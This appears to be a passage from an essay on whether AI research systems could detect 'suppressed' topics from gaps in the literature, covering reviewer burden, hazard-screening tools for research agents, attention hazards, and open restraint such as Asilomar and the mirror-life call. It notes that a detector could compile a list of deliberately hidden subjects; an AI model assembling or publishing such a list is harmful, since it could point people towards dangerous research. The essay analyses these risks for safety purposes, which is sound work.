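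Researchers could test this directly by giving systems the literature around historical gaps with known causes and asking for the most likely explanation of each gap. Soviet genetics and wartime fission would be poor choices on their own, because language models' training data already covers those histories. The researchers would need obscure or disguised cases, along with neglected and intractable topics to measure how often the systems mistake these for suppressed ones.

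### A reason to pause and ask a person

A system could still use the signatures to decide when to ask someone who knows the field whether they know why nobody has published on the idea. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) similarly leaves it to people to judge why a gap exists and whether it is appropriate. People may also need reminding to ask why a gap exists, since *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* teaches students to read empty cells as signs of opportunity.

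At the invented rates used earlier, a system that proposed 1,000 ideas would flag about 100, of which one or two would involve suppression. A specialist who spent half an hour on each flagged idea would need 50 hours. Reviewers who almost always find nothing may start approving ideas without much thought.

The burden would be much smaller if the system checked only ideas with serious consequences. If 20 of the 1,000 ideas involved physical experiments with possible hazards, the same signature would flag about two of them by chance. Ideas that aren't flagged should not be treated as cleared, because a signature misses some suppressed topics.

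Developers can also screen an idea for danger directly, without knowing why the area is empty. *SafeScientist* (2025) monitors prompts, oversees the discussion between AI agents, limits their tools and adds an ethical review. *SciTrace* (2026) builds on it by carrying warnings from one stage of research to the next and raising the risk level when certain kinds of warning appear together. Screening matters more for systems that can search widely, since *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 disciplines, reports harmfulness scores more than 32% higher for agents with deep research abilities.

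Direct screening can catch a danger that no one has restricted yet, which a search for signs of suppression cannot. But direct screening may miss an idea whose danger is obvious only to specialists, so in principle the two methods complement each other.

### Drawing attention to what people kept quiet

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. One kind is the attention hazard, which *types of information hazards* summarises as the risk that merely drawing attention to potent ideas or data can increase, even when they are already known. A detector of suppressed topics could create this hazard by turning scattered absences into a list of subjects that somebody thought worth hiding. Flyorov inferred from gaps in American physics journals that a subject was being hidden, and used this to urge Stalin to build a bomb.

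Such a list would be mostly wrong. At the rates above, a reader would have to search through dozens of harmless topics to find one that people had suppressed. This offers only limited protection, because an expert might quickly discard most of the harmless topics. The list would also become more dangerous as the detector improved, because fewer of its entries would be wrong.

Novelty scoring already surfaces avoided ideas, but an ordinary novelty score doesn't show that anyone avoided them. A "probably suppressed" label adds that information.

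How people use a detector matters more than whether one exists. Checking a single idea a system has already proposed reveals much less than scanning a whole field and publishing a ranking. A developer could send any flag privately to a reviewer and describe it only as an unexplained gap. Researchers could develop the methods on historical cases, where the subjects are no longer secret. These precautions would not stop someone from privately building a detector to find hidden subjects, but they would avoid doing that work for them.

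### Safety restraint and political censorship

The second objection is that the signatures do not show whether a restriction was justified. American physicists held back fission papers because they feared a German bomb, and Soviet officials suppressed genetics to protect Lysenko's doctrine. In both cases, work on a productive subject dropped while research on other subjects continued.

If an automated system avoided every suppressed topic, it would extend censorship to places the censor doesn't control. A system built in another country might avoid a subject because one government had cut its funding or removed its vocabulary. Censors could also create gaps to steer automated systems, as well as people, away from a topic. But a system that ignored all signs of suppression would override the decisions of researchers who had good reasons to stop, possibly without detecting those reasons.

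The natural response to a signature of suppression is to investigate the restriction and judge it on its merits. That requires information that publication counts don't provide: who imposed the restriction, what harm they wanted to prevent, whether that harm is plausible, whether independent experts agree, and whether the people affected can challenge the decision.

Builders still have to decide what a system does while it waits for an answer. If an experiment could cause serious and irreversible harm, waiting unnecessarily is usually safer than proceeding wrongly, because researchers can start a delayed study later but cannot withdraw a dangerous result. Applying this rule to every subject would be harmful. Soviet genetics lost most of two decades, and patients and farmers can suffer when research is not done. If a subject offends a government but poses no physical danger, the system should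 probably continue.

### Restraint that people declare openly

Much of this guesswork is unnecessary when researchers state what they are leaving alone and why. A pause on some recombinant DNA experiments began in 1974, when American biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues for one. In February 1975, the Asilomar conference replaced most of the pause with precautions that increased with the estimated risk, and recommended deferring only the most dangerous experiments. Anyone wondering why the work was missing could read the reasons and see how they changed.

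The recent call not to create mirror life is similar. Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024 a group of scientists publicly warned that such organisms could cause grave harm. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of them had worked towards creating mirror life before deciding against it. They do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and several American funders have said they will not pay for research that aims to create mirror life.

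The call also has a boundary that people can discuss. A brief by a United Nations advisory board, published by the United Nations University, describes the risks of mirror molecules as low and the risks of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. A system given this distinction would not need to avoid the whole subject, as it might if it relied on a drop in publications.

A voluntary call does not bind people who reject it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that an international code of conduct and commitments by scientists and funders could prepare the way for stronger government action. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) want the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. They advise starting early on legislation and treaties because both take a long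 time.

Announcing restraint openly risks drawing attention to the idea, but it allows wider cooperation. This makes more sense when others are likely to find the idea anyway and there is still time to act. In early 1939 Szilard preferred private agreements, because German physicists might have learned from an announcement which experiments mattered. Signatures in the literature would be most useful for finding private agreements like these, but exposing them could also do the most damage.

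Even an open declaration may not affect a novelty score. The AI Scientist might well find a paper that warns against an experiment, but it is instructed to check only whether a paper overlaps with the idea, and the warning does not describe the experiment being done. Developers could also have the model check whether any paper it finds urges researchers not to do the work. This would take less effort than looking for signatures, but someone would have to test whether models do it reliably.

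Review rules are easier for a system to apply because they name categories in advance. A 2012 US government policy required extra review, but not a ban, for federally funded research that involved any of 15 listed agents and toxins and fell into one of seven categories of experiment. A system could refer a matching proposal to a committee without guessing why few papers exist on its topic. But a list can become outdated, and a proposal just outside its categories may be as dangerous as one inside them.

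Governments can also write political restrictions as review rules, as the NIH did with its 2025 directives on DEI language. People successfully challenged those directives. A clear rule can still be a bad one, but it is easier to challenge than criteria that researchers have to guess, like the NIH's later word list.
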